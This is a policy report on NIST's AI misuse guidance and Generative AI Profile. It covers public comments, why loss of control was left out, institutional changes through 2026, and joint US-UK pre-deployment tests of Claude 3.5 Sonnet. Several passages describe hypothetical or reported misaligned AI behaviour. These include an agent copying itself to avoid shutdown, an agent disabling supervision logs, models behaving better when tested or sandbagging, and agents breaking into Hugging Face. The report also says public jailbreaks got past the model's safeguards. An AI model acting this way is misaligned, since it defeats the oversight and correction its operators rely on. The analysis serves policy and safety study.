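In comments due by March 15, 2025, safety and civil-liberties groups asked the institute to restore or strengthen several points it had weakened. The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, first asked in its *Comment on AISI's Second Draft* (2025) that companies determine unacceptable levels of risk before measuring anything, much as the first draft had recommended. It also asked for protection from retaliation for employees who raise concerns in good faith, reports of security incidents as well as confirmed misuse, and examples of release strategies for different degrees of openness.

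CDT called the second draft "a marked improvement" but asked that independent experts take part in threat profiling, evaluation design and red-teaming, and that independent evaluators have access before release, because employees have a strong interest in the outcome of a risk assessment. It also asked the institute to explain the purpose of each record it recommends, since a document for outsiders needs a different form from one for internal use. CDT praised the institute for more robust advice on weighing a model's benefits against its risks, but that advice is hard to find in the main text. In the first draft, the institute told developers to weigh the two when setting thresholds, whereas the corresponding recommendation in the second draft concerns the costs and benefits of safeguards.

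Commenters also had different priorities for monitoring. In *Comments on NIST AI 800-1* (2025), the Institute for Security and Technology, a security think tank, proposed adding a practice in which developers study the misuse they caught, the misuse they initially missed and the reasons safeguards failed. The institute had already recommended periodic checks of detection systems, but a developer can pass its own checks and still miss what real attackers do. CDT worried more about ordinary users, who may type highly sensitive information into a chatbot, and wanted developers to use methods that show staff only anonymized, aggregated information. The two requests are compatible in principle, though investigating a missed case may require more detail than aggregated data contain.

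Biosecurity specialists welcomed the chemical and biological appendix and wanted it to go further. In *NIST AI 800-1 2pd, Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security asked for studies of how well safeguards reduce risk. One such study could give different groups versions of a model with different safeguards. Northfield would need such evidence to support its estimate that its safeguards remove 60 percent of the added risk.

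The center also wanted NIST to advise developers directly not to make dangerous, transmissible agents to test whether a model can help produce them. The institute had written only that organizations typically find safe substitutes valuable. In the first round, the center had warned that developers might run more dangerous experiments if they felt pressure to confirm their red teams' findings. It now also asked for more attention to accidents, such as a model giving a well-meaning researcher instructions for a supposedly harmless substance that turns out to be toxic.

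The center's main objection was still to the document's focus on language models. Specialized models trained on biological data can help design new pathogens, and the center considered the most capable of them the greatest source of that risk. It repeated its first-round request to include these models and asked for tests of whether a general-purpose model could help a non-expert use a specialized one. NIST had opened a separate inquiry into biological and chemical models in October 2024, and the center wanted the misuse guidance to refer to any resulting advice. The Center for AI Policy accepted the focus on misuse but asked NIST for a companion document on technical dangers such as loss of control.

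## Why did the guidance leave out loss of control?

Loss of control occurs when an AI system acts against its operators' intentions and they can't readily correct or stop it. For example, an agent might copy itself to another computer before its operators can shut it down. Neither the misuse guidance nor the Generative AI Profile covers this danger, although the executive order behind both documents names it. Some research organizations that commented on the drafts asked NIST to address it.

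### How the two documents exclude it

Executive Order 14110 lists "permitting the evasion of human control or oversight" among the abilities that could make a model a dual-use foundation model. This wording could refer to evasion by the model itself or by a person who uses the model to get around the authorities. The U.S. AI Safety Institute treated deception only as something people do with a model in the first draft of its misuse guidance, where it listed "aid deception and obfuscation" as a form of misuse, next to weapons development and cyberattacks. It dropped the phrase from the corresponding list in the second draft.

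Both drafts quote the order's full definition but cover only deliberate misuse. In a note to each, the institute says the draft doesn't cover accidental harm to public safety. A model might qualify as a dual-use foundation model solely because it could evade its operators' control, yet its developer would find 94 recommendations on misuse and none on that ability.

The U.S. AI Safety Institute's misuse-risk guidance refers developers to other documents, including the Generative AI Profile, for risks outside its scope. But loss of control isn't among the Profile's twelve risks. NIST had set aside "speculative risks" from more advanced systems, and its shortened definition of a dual-use foundation model leaves out evasion of human control.

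NIST came closer to covering loss of control in its April 2024 draft of the Profile than in the final version. The law firm Sheppard Mullin's *NIST Updates AI RMF as Mandated by the White House Executive Order* (2024) reproduces the draft's list of risks, in which the category "human-AI configuration" included misaligned or badly specified goals and "deceptive or obfuscating behaviors by AI systems". In the final version, NIST kept the category but limited its definition to how people respond to AI, for instance by relying on it too much or becoming attached to it. The final version still includes some material on deception under confabulation, where NIST notes that a model could falsely claim to be human.

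A few of the Profile's general actions could still help. A plan to halt an unacceptably risky system (GV-1.3-007) would be useful whether the system was helping a terrorist or ignoring its operators. The action on circumvention (MS-2.6-007) is less suitable because it concerns weaknesses that let someone get around safety measures, and a developer worried about loss of control would also have to test whether the system itself looks for them.

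### Stated reasons and likely ones

NIST explained the limits of the Profile, but the institute gave no reason for restricting its guidance to misuse. The other explanations are inferences.

| Possible reason | Generative AI Profile | Misuse guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Too little evidence | Stated by NIST | Not stated |
| Immature measurement | Stated as an obstacle to estimating risks | Stated as an obstacle to managing misuse, not as a reason for the scope |
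| National-security remit | No sign of it | Inferred from the institute's mandate and choice of topics |
| A method that needs an attacker | Doesn't apply | Inferred from the procedure |
| Politics of 2024 | Inferred from the timing | Inferred from the timing |

NIST included only risks with existing evidence in the Profile, but said that future revisions would add others as new evidence appeared. It also wrote that risks were harder to estimate because the science of AI measurement and safety was immature. A risk had to have been studied to be included, but the studies didn't have to show that the danger was large, as the Profile's many actions on CBRN weapons show.

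Immature measurement can't fully explain the scope of the misuse guidance. The institute also called its approaches to managing misuse "nascent", yet it wrote 58 pages about them. Phuong and colleagues had already published some relevant tests, for self-proliferation and self-reasoning, in March 2024. The institute's staff also knew the wider field, since the first endnote of the first draft cites a survey by Anwar and colleagues of unsolved problems in making language models safe and aligned with human intentions.

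The institute's national-security remit is a more plausible explanation. The institute described its subject as deliberate harm to "public safety or national security", and it wrote specialized appendices on chemical, biological and cyber misuse. An agency with these concerns would probably start with terrorists, criminals and hostile governments. But the order called for guidelines on the safety of dual-use models in general, so it didn't require the institute to stop there.

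The procedure in the guidance may also have made loss of control hard to include. Suppose Northfield uses its model as an agent that maintains the company's servers, and worries that the agent will switch off the logs its engineers use to supervise it. A threat profile starts with someone who wants to cause harm, and this case has no such person. Marginal risk is measured by comparing what an attacker can do with and without the model, but Northfield's agent is dangerous only because Northfield runs it. Red-teamers who imitate criminals would learn little about what the agent does when nobody is attacking. Forecasting from earlier models, elicitation and a margin of safety would still be useful, but the institute would have had to rewrite the central steps.

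Politics may have played a part too. On July 15, 2024, eleven days before NIST released both documents, the Republican Party adopted a platform that promised to repeal Biden's order. An institute that depended on the order had reason to focus on dangers that both parties already took seriously. But no document connects the platform to the guidance's scope, and the timing alone is weak evidence.

NIST had raised the subject a few years earlier. While preparing the AI RMF in 2021, it wrote that people dealing with catastrophic risks should consider "the need to ensure the alignment of ever more powerful advanced AI systems". The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organization, quoted this passage in its comment on the framework's first draft.

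### Who asked NIST to include it?

Apollo Research raised the issue before NIST published a draft of either document. When NIST asked for information about its tasks under the order, Apollo wrote that society would benefit most from AI if the risk from "accidents, misuse or loss of control" was acceptable to citizens.

GovAI's *Comments on NIST's Draft Profile on Generative AI* asked NIST to add six risks, including loss of control, accidents, and persuasion and deception.

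The most detailed request came from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the dangers of AI systems more capable than people. Its *Comments on NIST AI 600-1, AI RMF* (2024) proposed a separate category for *misalignment*, meaning that an AI system's objectives or behavior don't match what people want. MIRI argued that the draft's human-AI category combined two different problems. People can trust a chatbot too much even if it has no harmful tendencies, and a misaligned system can cause harm without anyone interacting with it.

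MIRI also suggested specific actions for the Profile. Developers would:

- test whether a system can evade or manipulate its own evaluations;
- have red-teamers act as if the system were working against its safety measures;
- check regularly whether the people operating a system understand what it is doing;
- make sure they can deactivate a system even when there is strong economic or social pressure to keep it running;
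- make a positive case for safety before continuing to develop or deploy a system that could cause large-scale harm.

MIRI proposed limiting NIST's human-AI category to aversion to AI, over-reliance on it, treating it as human, and emotional attachment to it, and moving the rest to a new misalignment category. NIST's final definition closely matches the first half of that proposal, but NIST didn't create the misalignment category. All four problems were already in the draft, so the match doesn't prove that NIST was following MIRI. MIRI had asked for more attention to misalignment, and the final definitions gave it less than the draft's did.

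In its September 2024 comment on the misuse guidance, MIRI (2024) accepted the focus on misuse and looked forward to later guidance on accidents and misalignment. It pointed out that the risks overlap, since criminals may run a powerful model without proper precautions or use it to speed up unsafe AI development. Guidance on misuse could therefore prevent some accidents, but it would do nothing to stop a careful company from losing control of its own system.

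### Should guidance wait for evidence?

MIRI conceded that misalignment risks "may seem speculative" and that the AI systems of 2024 lacked many of the abilities that would make these risks serious. But it wrote that nobody should assume a risk is small because it is hard to measure. Including only risks that already have evidence may also work badly for rare disasters, because the most convincing evidence could be the disaster itself.

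Even good test results can leave a lot of uncertainty. Suppose Northfield runs its server agent 1,000 times in a test environment, and the agent never touches the logs. At the 95 percent confidence level, the true rate of incidents could still be as high as about 0.3 percent, or about 300 incidents in 100,000 tasks. This calculation assumes that the agent behaves the same way in tests as in real use. If it behaves better when it recognizes a test, this upper limit could be much too low.

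The reply is that guidance has little content if nobody can measure what it covers. SIIA made a version of this argument when it asked for "aspirational" labels in the misuse guidance. The argument is stronger for loss of control, for which developers had fewer tests in 2024. NIST could have told them to keep their systems under control, but they would not have known which test to run or what result was good enough. A developer might also have passed a poor test and felt safer than it should have.

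MIRI shared this worry. It doubted that developers could carry out many of the institute's recommendations effectively, and it warned that evaluations could create a false sense of security. But it drew a different conclusion, arguing that when a developer can't tell how capable a powerful model is, it may be wrong to release the model widely. The developer could instead offer the model through its own service, so that it can withdraw access later.

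MIRI also wanted numerical limits that outside experts had at least reviewed. In its example, a developer would promise not to deploy a model in a way that created more than a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing over 1,000 people. MIRI admitted there were no good methods for telling whether a model had crossed such a limit. For the most severe risks, it therefore recommended an independently assessed safety case, which puts the burden of proof on the developer. It feared that developers would otherwise get used to making weak arguments that their models were within the limits, and would later rely on the same arguments for misaligned systems, for which the arguments would be even less valid.

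The reply is a convincing reason not to set a threshold for loss of control, because any threshold set in 2024 would have been largely a guess. But many precautions don't depend on knowing the probability, so the reply is a weaker reason to say nothing about the risk. Northfield can keep its agent from changing the logs, decide who may shut the agent down, and record every attempt to exceed its permissions. NIST could have named loss of control as a risk, recommended steps like these, and been open about how little anyone knew, much as it did for misuse.

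### Documents that did include it

A team at the University of California, Berkeley, showed that the AI RMF can cover loss of control. In 2023, it published a risk-management profile for general-purpose AI based on the AI RMF, as NIST's Generative AI Profile is. In Tech Policy Press' *Can We Manage the Risks of General-Purpose AI Systems*, members of the team argued that standards for these systems should include criteria for unacceptable risk. They also wanted the standards to be mandatory for developers and enforceable by regulators.

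The Berkeley team later updated its profile with actions and resources from NIST's. It also expanded its treatment of manipulation and deception, models' awareness of their own situation, and *sandbagging*, in which a model deliberately underperforms on a test. These topics all appear under Map 5.1, the AI RMF subcategory on the likelihood and size of a system's effects. NIST could have put them there too, so the framework's structure doesn't explain their absence from the Generative AI Profile. The Berkeley team still listed AI agents and interpretability methods for large models as issues for future versions.

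Unlike NIST's guidance, the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, names loss of control as a risk. It is one of four that developers of the most advanced models commit to assessing, along with CBRN weapons, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Under the code, loss of control means that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. Developers are supposed to consider what a model tends to do (its *propensities*) as well as what it can do. Signing the code is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act.

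The code offers no better way to measure the danger than NIST had, and it sets no numerical limit. It requires each developer to define its own levels of risk, explain why they are appropriate, and say what it will do when a model reaches them. This leaves developers a lot of discretion, as the misuse guidance does, but they have to address the subject.

Some companies had already covered loss of control in their frontier safety frameworks. In the first draft of the misuse guidance, the institute cited policies from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind in an endnote on threat profiles. All three policies included some form of autonomy as a danger. Under its policy, for example, OpenAI tracked "model autonomy" as well as cybersecurity, CBRN threats and persuasion. The institute used only the parts of these policies that concerned misuse.

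Developers' frameworks also show how hard loss of control is to measure. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025), one company had a numerical threshold for loss of control, which required a dishonesty rate below 1 in 2 on a test called MASK. For biological and chemical risks, the same company required the model to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions. The two rates aren't directly comparable because they measure different things, but a dishonesty limit of 50 percent offers little assurance. Honesty is also only one part of staying under control. An agent could switch off the logs and truthfully report doing so only when it was too late to prevent the damage.

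This threshold is easy to check but is a poor measure of the danger, which supports the case against setting numbers too early. The company planned to add thresholds based on other tests. Developers' plans for reducing the risk of loss of control are also still badly underdeveloped.

### What changed in 2026

By 2026, NIST was working on incidents in which nobody had misused a system. On May 14, it held a workshop on managing AI incidents with more than 400 participants from government, industry, universities and elsewhere. *AI Incident Management*, NIST's slides for the event, describes two planned projects. The first would update NIST's cybersecurity advice to deal with attacks on AI systems. The second would develop recommendations for responding to both misuse and malfunction, concentrating on harm to national security and public safety. The misuse guidance covers the same kinds of harm,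 but only when they result from deliberate acts.

Responding to a request for information on the security of AI agents, Apollo Research urged NIST to also consider advanced agents that AI companies use internally, particularly to automate AI research. A developer could lose control of such an agent without releasing it. This became less hypothetical in July 2026, when OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face during a test.

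NIST announced its report on the workshop, Internal Report (IR) 8621, in *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a bulletin dated November 2. The report covers cyberattacks on AI systems and harm from "misuse, malfunction, or unintended actions". It describes participants' views on current practice, gaps in preparation and response, and who should be responsible for what. It is a record of a discussion and a basis for future work, so developers can't follow it as they could follow the misuse guidance.

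*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (October 2026) is voluntary guidance on agents that act beyond their instructions. NIST's renamed institute wrote it with the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency.

Neither publication amends the Generative AI Profile or the misuse guidance. The three agencies built their guidance on NIST's Cybersecurity Framework and on SP 800-61, its guide to responding to cybersecurity incidents. NIST's announcement of IR 8621 lists an update to SP 800-61 and possible new resources for model developers as future work, but doesn't mention revising either of the 2024 documents. The workshop slides list existing resources for participants to examine, including some from NIST, international standards bodies and Japan's AI safety institute. The Profile isn't among them, even though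 incident disclosure was one of its four main subjects.

NIST therefore added loss of control to its work through cybersecurity, where it already had established guidance and a procedure for handling incidents. This let NIST respond to events quickly, but it left the older documents unchanged. A company that relies on the Profile alone will still find nothing about systems that act against their operators' intentions. NIST said in 2024 that it would add risks to the Profile when the evidence supported them, but it had not published a revision by early December 2026.

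## What happened to the documents after the change of administration?

NIST has not revised, renumbered or withdrawn the Generative AI Profile, and it never finalized the misuse guidance. But President Trump revoked the order behind both documents, his administration twice renamed the institute that wrote the misuse guidance, and NIST began rewriting the framework the Profile is based on.

| Date | Event |
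|---|---|
| January 15, 2025 | The U.S. AI Safety Institute (AISI) releases the second draft of the misuse guidance |
| January 20, 2025 | Trump revokes Executive Order 14110 |
| June 3, 2025 | Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turns AISI into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) |
| July 23, 2025 | The White House publishes its AI Action Plan, with an instruction to revise the AI RMF |
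| April 7, 2026 | NIST releases a concept note for another AI RMF profile |
| September 29, 2026 | Trump orders agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" |
| By October 12, 2026 | CAISI has become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) |
| November 2026 | NIST releases two AI drafts with numbers in a new series, SP 2400 |

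### What the revocation did and didn't do

Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day in office, five days after the institute released its second draft. On January 23 he signed a replacement, Executive Order 14179, whose stated policy is to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" (Federal Register, 2025). He gave his advisers 180 days to write an action plan and also had them review what agencies had done under Biden's order. Agencies were to suspend, revise or rescind anything that conflicted with the new policy.

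The revocation of Biden's order ended the requirement for developers of the largest models to report their red-team results to the government, so the misuse guidance lost its only direct link to a legal requirement. It also ended the order's instruction to NIST to write such guidelines, which removed one reason to finish them. The revocation did not cancel the second draft's other source of authority, the national security memorandum of October 2024.

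Revoking an executive order does not withdraw what an agency has already published under it. The publication belongs to the agency and stays in place until the agency removes it. NIST also didn't need Biden's order to give advice on AI. It still bases the AI RMF, which the Profile applies to generative AI, on the National AI Initiative Act of 2020, a law that only Congress can repeal.

Suppose Northfield had signed a contract in December 2024 that required it to follow the Profile. That obligation would still have applied on January 21 because it came from the contract. If Northfield had also been preparing a red-team report for the Commerce Department, it could have stopped work on the report that day.

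Voluntary guidance is also easy to withdraw. An agency that wants to repeal a binding regulation usually has to propose the change, take comments and give reasons that will stand up in court. NIST could withdraw a voluntary guide with a notice on its website, and the review under the new order gave it an opportunity. Instead, NIST updated its page on the misuse guidance on February 4, 2025, and kept the comment period open until March 15, almost eight weeks after the revocation.

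### Departures and a new research agreement

The institute's first director, Elizabeth Kelly, left in February 2025. Later that month, news outlets reported that NIST was preparing to dismiss about 500 employees still on probation. This particularly threatened the institute because it was about a year old and had hired many of its staff recently. Far fewer employees were dismissed in March.

Slides that NIST (2025) presented in June list acting heads for several offices, including finance, legal affairs and standards coordination. Those offices serve the whole agency, so the slides are evidence that NIST lacked permanent leaders but not that the institute had lost its technical staff.

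In March, Will Knight reported in *Wired* that the institute had sent a new cooperative research agreement to its consortium of companies, universities and nonprofits. In the new agreement, the institute no longer mentioned "AI safety", "responsible AI" or "AI fairness", and it asked members to prioritize reducing "ideological bias". It also left out work on tracing where content comes from and labeling synthetic content.

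The research agreement did not change the published Profile, but it shows how far the institute's priorities had moved. Content provenance had been central to the Profile, so NIST would probably have chosen different actions if it had started the Profile in March 2025.

### From AISI to CAISI

Lutnick announced the first renaming on June 3, 2025. He said national security had been used as a cover for censorship and regulation, and promised that such standards would no longer limit innovators. NIST's slides describe the change as a reform of the institute, which would stay within NIST and become industry's main government contact for testing and joint research on commercial AI systems.

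Supporters of the institute were relieved that it still existed. In a statement that MacKenzie published in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation welcomed "the continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name". The British government had also dropped the word "safety" that February, when it renamed its own AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute.

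### Which of the twelve risks would the Action Plan affect?

In the AI Action Plan of July 23, 2025, the White House told NIST to revise the AI RMF "to eliminate references to misinformation, Diversity, Equity, and Inclusion, and climate change". NIST repeats this instruction above the framework's text on its website and says a revision is in progress. More than 16 months later, it had not published the revision.

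The instruction mentions only the framework and does not affect the misuse guidance. But NIST would have good reason to revise the Profile as well, because the Profile follows the framework's structure and three of its twelve risks correspond to the subjects in the instruction.

| Subject in the Action Plan | Risk in the Profile | What is at stake |
|---|---|---|
| Misinformation | Information integrity | About a third of the 212 actions have this tag, many of them on tracing content |
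| Diversity, equity and inclusion | Harmful bias or homogenization | Tests for discrimination and for worse performance with some groups |
| Climate change | Environmental impacts | Four actions |

The effect would depend on whether NIST removed only the three terms in the instruction or the subjects too. The framework's executive summary contains none of the terms, but it discusses "inequitable" outcomes, sustainability and harm to the planet. NIST would cut much of that passage if it removed the subjects, but none of it if it removed only the terms.

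The same is true of the Profile. One environmental action calls for measuring or estimating the energy and water that a model uses (MS-2.12-003), which a company might do to control costs. Watermarks and metadata can help expose forged invoices as well as political disinformation, so NIST could keep most of the provenance actions and describe them as protection against fraud. Whatever NIST called the problem, a hospital would still want to know whether its program writes worse summaries for some groups of patients.

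Deleting the information integrity risk would do the most damage to the Profile because so many actions depend on it. The instruction would hardly affect the risks that the Profile shares with the misuse guidance, such as CBRN weapons and hacking.

### How AI became "super intelligence"

Trump signed Executive Order 14434, published on the White House's website as *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), on September 29, 2026. According to Stanciuc's *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (2026), the order covers letters, press statements, websites, reports and policy documents. It exempts old rules, contracts and grants, so nobody has to rewrite an old contract that mentions the "AI Risk Management Framework".

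Trump had argued at the United Nations a week earlier that "artificial" made the technology sound fake. According to a White House fact sheet, the old term implied that AI tools merely copied human thinking. Stanciuc adds that Trump had polled his social media followers on two alternatives, and that the order mentions no other consultation. *Trump and CEOs try to shed AI's toxic branding* (Lawler, 2026) described the new label as part of an effort to change how people talk about an unpopular technology.

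None of these reasons concerns how AI systems work, and the order keeps the existing legal definition of AI. Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, had 60 days, until November 28, to draft a new definition for Congress and advise on whether it should replace the statutory one.

The institute's second renaming probably followed from this order. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) used the name CAISSI on October 12, so the name changed either shortly before the signing or within two weeks after it. The administration replaced a term in the name and also moved "innovation" ahead of "standards."

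NIST adopted the new term quickly. On August 4, it was still announcing a project to "Accelerate AI Innovation" (NIST, 2026). By September 30, the day after Trump signed the order, the agency's long-standing topic page on AI had the new title *Super intelligence* (NIST, 2017). On October 22, *Revision Now Available for Public Comment* (NIST, 2026) listed super intelligence among the technologies that a general guide to technology risk covers.

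NIST has applied the term unevenly to older work. Its topic page still links to the "AI Risk Management Framework", but its cybersecurity center, the NCCoE, renamed the unfinished Cyber AI Profile the *Cyber SI Profile*. The profile uses the new title even for working sessions that the center held in the spring of 2026, months before the order. CAISSI's website still has a headline about a "CAISI Assessment".

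The State Department similarly treated old and new texts differently. DiMolfetta and Heckman (2026) report in *State Department orders ‘super intelligence’ wording across all official communications* that its internal instructions cover emails, speeches and official titles but preserve legal language and historical records. Anyone looking for federal guidance on AI now has to search for both "artificial intelligence" and "super intelligence".

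### The present status and numbers of the documents

As of early December 2026, NIST had not published a final version of the misuse guidance, although some websites state that it did so in mid-2025. The only version on NIST's own list of the institute's work was the second public draft, from January 2025. It would be surprising for NIST to leave out a final version, because the list includes much smaller items, such as a research agreement with a nonprofit. The websites' mistake may come from the renaming in June 2025, when the institute was in the news.

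NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* page still lists the Generative AI Profile with its original number and its release date of July 26, 2024. NIST added a notice to the page in April 2026 that could cause a similar misunderstanding about this profile. The notice concerns a different profile, on trustworthy AI in critical infrastructure, for which NIST has a concept note, a step that comes before a first draft.

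The new series of numbers is another possible source of confusion.

| Subject | Older number | Number in the new series |
|---|---|---|
| AI RMF | AI 100-1 | None |
| Attacks on AI systems | AI 100-2 | SP 2400-102 (draft, November 9, 2026) |
| Generative AI Profile | AI 600-1 | None |
| Misuse guidance | AI 800-1 | None |
| Measuring how much a model helps people | None | SP 2400-801 (draft, November 24, 2026) |

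SP 2400-102, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin, 2026), is a draft of a new edition of NIST's AI 100-2. The previous edition was published in March 2025 under the same title. The new draft concentrates on attacks on AI agents, and NIST invites comments until December 18 (NIST, 2026).

SP 2400-801 is the draft on uplift studies and does not replace AI 800-1, the misuse guidance, although a reader might expect it to from this example. A lawyer who assumed that it did could write a contract meant to cover theft, safeguards and release but cite a document about how to run an experiment.

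NIST kept using the old series well after the change of administration. By the spring of 2026, it had published AI 800-3, on the statistics of model evaluations, and AI 800-4, on monitoring AI systems after deployment, without finishing the first in the series. The SP 2400 numbers appeared about six weeks after Trump's order on super intelligence, which suggests that NIST wanted a series without "AI" in its name. So far it has used them for new drafts and has not renumbered the two documents from July 2024.

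### A new mission or new language?

The institute has been renamed twice, and its list of tasks is good evidence that little changed the second time. SSTI, a nonprofit that follows technology policy, reproduced the start of CAISI's list in 2025. That excerpt matches the start of the list in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* almost word for word. NIST replaced "AI" with "SI" and shortened a reference to its Information Technology Laboratory and other units to "NIST staff". The institute is still supposed to develop guidelines, help industry write voluntary standards, and sign voluntary agreements with developers.

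The first renaming came with a more substantial change in tasks. CAISSI's list, inherited from CAISI, includes evaluating the AI systems of foreign adversaries, looking for hidden backdoors in them, and guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology abroad. These tasks are as much about competition between countries as about preventing harm. They have little to do with the twelve risks in the Profile, which affect a hospital or school wherever its software comes from.

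The institute's mission changed less on misuse. Its list includes focusing on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". The U.S. AI Safety Institute had written its two specialized appendices on the same subjects in the last days of the Biden administration. The focus on "demonstrable" risks also resembles NIST's 2024 decision to leave "speculative risks" out of the Profile. The emphasis on national security therefore began before Trump took office, and his administration strengthened it.

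The evidence on staff and money is weaker. The institute lost its first director, but it stayed open and continued its technical work. Longterm Wiki's *US AI Safety Institute (now CAISI)* lists six technical teams in April 2026, including ones for cyber and for chemical and biological risks, and more than 280 organizations in the consortium. The site is run by volunteers, not the government, so its figures are only a rough guide. In its 2024 budget, Congress gave NIST up to $10 million to set up the institute, a fifth of Davidson and colleagues' estimate of the computing cost of training GPT-4. With so little money, the institute depended on companies' cooperation both before and after it was renamed.

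The institute's output changed more visibly, with less effort spent on telling American developers how to decide whether to release a model and more on measuring models itself. Before the first renaming, NIST's list includes the misuse guidance, tests of a model run jointly with Britain before its release, and the first meeting of an international network of AI safety institutes. Later entries include at least four about models from two Chinese companies, DeepSeek and Z.ai, as well as technical reports on measurement and an agreement to support federal purchasing.

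The institute still did some safety work after June 2025, though it now usually describes such work as security. Its October 2026 guidance for developers covers agents that act beyond their instructions, a danger that the misuse guidance left out. The work with Britain also continued under the new names.

Changes in who runs the institute may matter more than either new name. According to a report that Reuters summarized in October 2026, Lutnick had about six months earlier invited Kratsios and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, to manage the institute jointly. The White House planned to move three senior officials there, who would report to the two men. NIST normally develops its guidance through public drafts, while White House officials work under closer political direction and have less need to publish what they write.

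CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that in August 2026 the White House finalized a voluntary framework for testing the most advanced models but did not release it. Outsiders could compare the two drafts of the misuse guidance line by line and object to what the institute had weakened, but they can't review the unreleased framework this way.

NIST still works in public, with open comment periods on both SP 2400 drafts. The draft on uplift studies develops a method that the misuse guidance covered only in an appendix. The institute may never finish the misuse guidance as a single document, but it is still working on some of the measurement problems that made the guidance hard to apply. It has published no comparable successor to the advice on release, which was the weakest part of that guidance's second draft.

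## How have federal evaluators used and developed the methods?

The U.S. AI Safety Institute was testing models while it wrote the misuse guidance. With the UK AI Safety Institute, it published a test of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet in November 2024 and one of OpenAI's o1 in December. Both tests came out between the two drafts of the guidance, and the second draft cites them. Because the institute could apply its own advice and then revise it, a match between a test and the second draft doesn't show which influenced the other.

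### The test of Claude 3.5 Sonnet

Anthropic gave the two institutes access to the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet for a limited period before releasing it on October 22, 2024. They tested it separately and shared their findings with the company before the release. NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* lists four areas of testing: biology, cybersecurity, software and AI development, and the strength of the model's safeguards. The institutes included software development because a model that can't do a task alone might still help someone build a tool that can.

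They compared the model with an earlier version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and with OpenAI's o1-preview and GPT-4o.

| Test | Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Best comparison model |
|---|---|---|
| US: 40 public cybersecurity challenges | 32.5% solved | 35% solved |
| UK: "apprentice"-level challenges, from a set of 47 | 36% solved | 29% solved |
| US: improving machine-learning models (100% is the most that people achieved) | 57% | 48% |
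| UK: software engineering tasks | 66% solved | 64% solved |
| UK: general reasoning tasks | 47% solved | 35% solved |

These scores are for a model more than two years old and don't show what current models can do, but the methods have remained useful for longer.

For many of the tasks, the testers turned the model into an agent by running it in a simple loop (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024). The testing software sent the model a description of the task, a list of tools and a record of what had happened so far. The model reasoned in words and proposed an action. The software carried out that action in an isolated virtual environment, added the result to the record and started again. Depending on the task, the agent could run commands, write programs, edit files or reverse-engineer compiled software. The loop ended when the agent finished or ran out of steps.

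### Where the testers followed the guidance and where they didn't

In the cyber appendix of the misuse guidance, the institute suggests improving prompts and tools on practice tasks and then measuring performance on separate ones. The testers followed this approach, running preliminary tests on a development set and fixing problems that limited the model's performance before running the full set. At the end, they also corrected a few bugs in the test tasks themselves, which slightly weakens the separation between practice and test tasks.

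The biology test shows why this effort matters. The US institute used part of LAB-Bench, a public set of multiple-choice questions on practical research tasks. Leading models were already at or near expert level on many tests of textbook knowledge, so a slightly higher score on those would have revealed little. Without tools, the model did significantly worse than experts with doctorates in every category tested, including DNA and protein sequences, except questions about tables in research papers. With bioinformatics software, it outperformed both the experts and the comparison models on the sequence questions.

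The testers still fell well short of the advice to "maximize model performance". They had little time and spent much less on each task than paying a person to do it would have cost. US AISI and UK AISI acknowledged that users would probably find ways to get more out of the model and to bypass its safeguards more thoroughly. NIST's list of techniques for the test doesn't include further training, which is another way to bring out a model's abilities. The first draft of the guidance had asked only for "reasonably optimized" systems, which describes this test better. US AISI raised the standard two months after publishing the results. Experience with the test may have been a reason, but US AISI didn't say so.

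The number of attempts also affects how capable a model appears. When a user could easily check whether an agent had succeeded, the testers often counted a task as solved if at least one of *N* attempts worked. This measure is known as *Pass@N*. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, then:

Pass@N = 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>N</sup>

An agent with a 5 percent chance of success per attempt has a 40 percent chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts, and a chance of more than 99 percent in 100. An attacker who can see whether an attempt has worked has little reason to stop at ten. The number of attempts tested, *N*, therefore reflects an assumption about how patient and well funded the attacker is. A developer following the misuse guidance would have to base *N* on a threat profile, whereas the institutes gave every model the same number of attempts.

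The testers used the comparison models as a baseline, much as the guidance's focus on marginal risk requires. They had designed their agents mainly for the two versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. This made the testers less likely to overlook a jump in the new model's abilities, but it could also exaggerate small differences between it and OpenAI's model. That bias was sensible for a safety test, but it makes the scores a poor guide to which company had the better model. The published tests also didn't compare people who had the model with people who didn't, so they couldn't show how much an attacker would gain from it.

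The US institute tested the safeguards with publicly available *jailbreaks*, which are inputs designed to make a model answer requests it should refuse, and they worked in most cases. The UK institute, which also had its own jailbreaks, could routinely get around the safeguards too. Under the misuse guidance, a red team should know at least as much as an attacker would, and a team with only public methods may not meet that standard. That limitation hardly mattered here, because the success of a weak attack is good evidence that a safeguard is weak. If the public jailbreaks had failed, Anthropic would have learned much less about how well the model would withstand a more inventive attacker.

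The institutes documented their work almost as fully as the guidance recommends. They gave the exact model versions, settings, tools and scoring method, so another evaluator could repeat much of their work with public tasks. The UK institute did not publish its biology findings or say why, although the guidance allows withholding details that would endanger the public.

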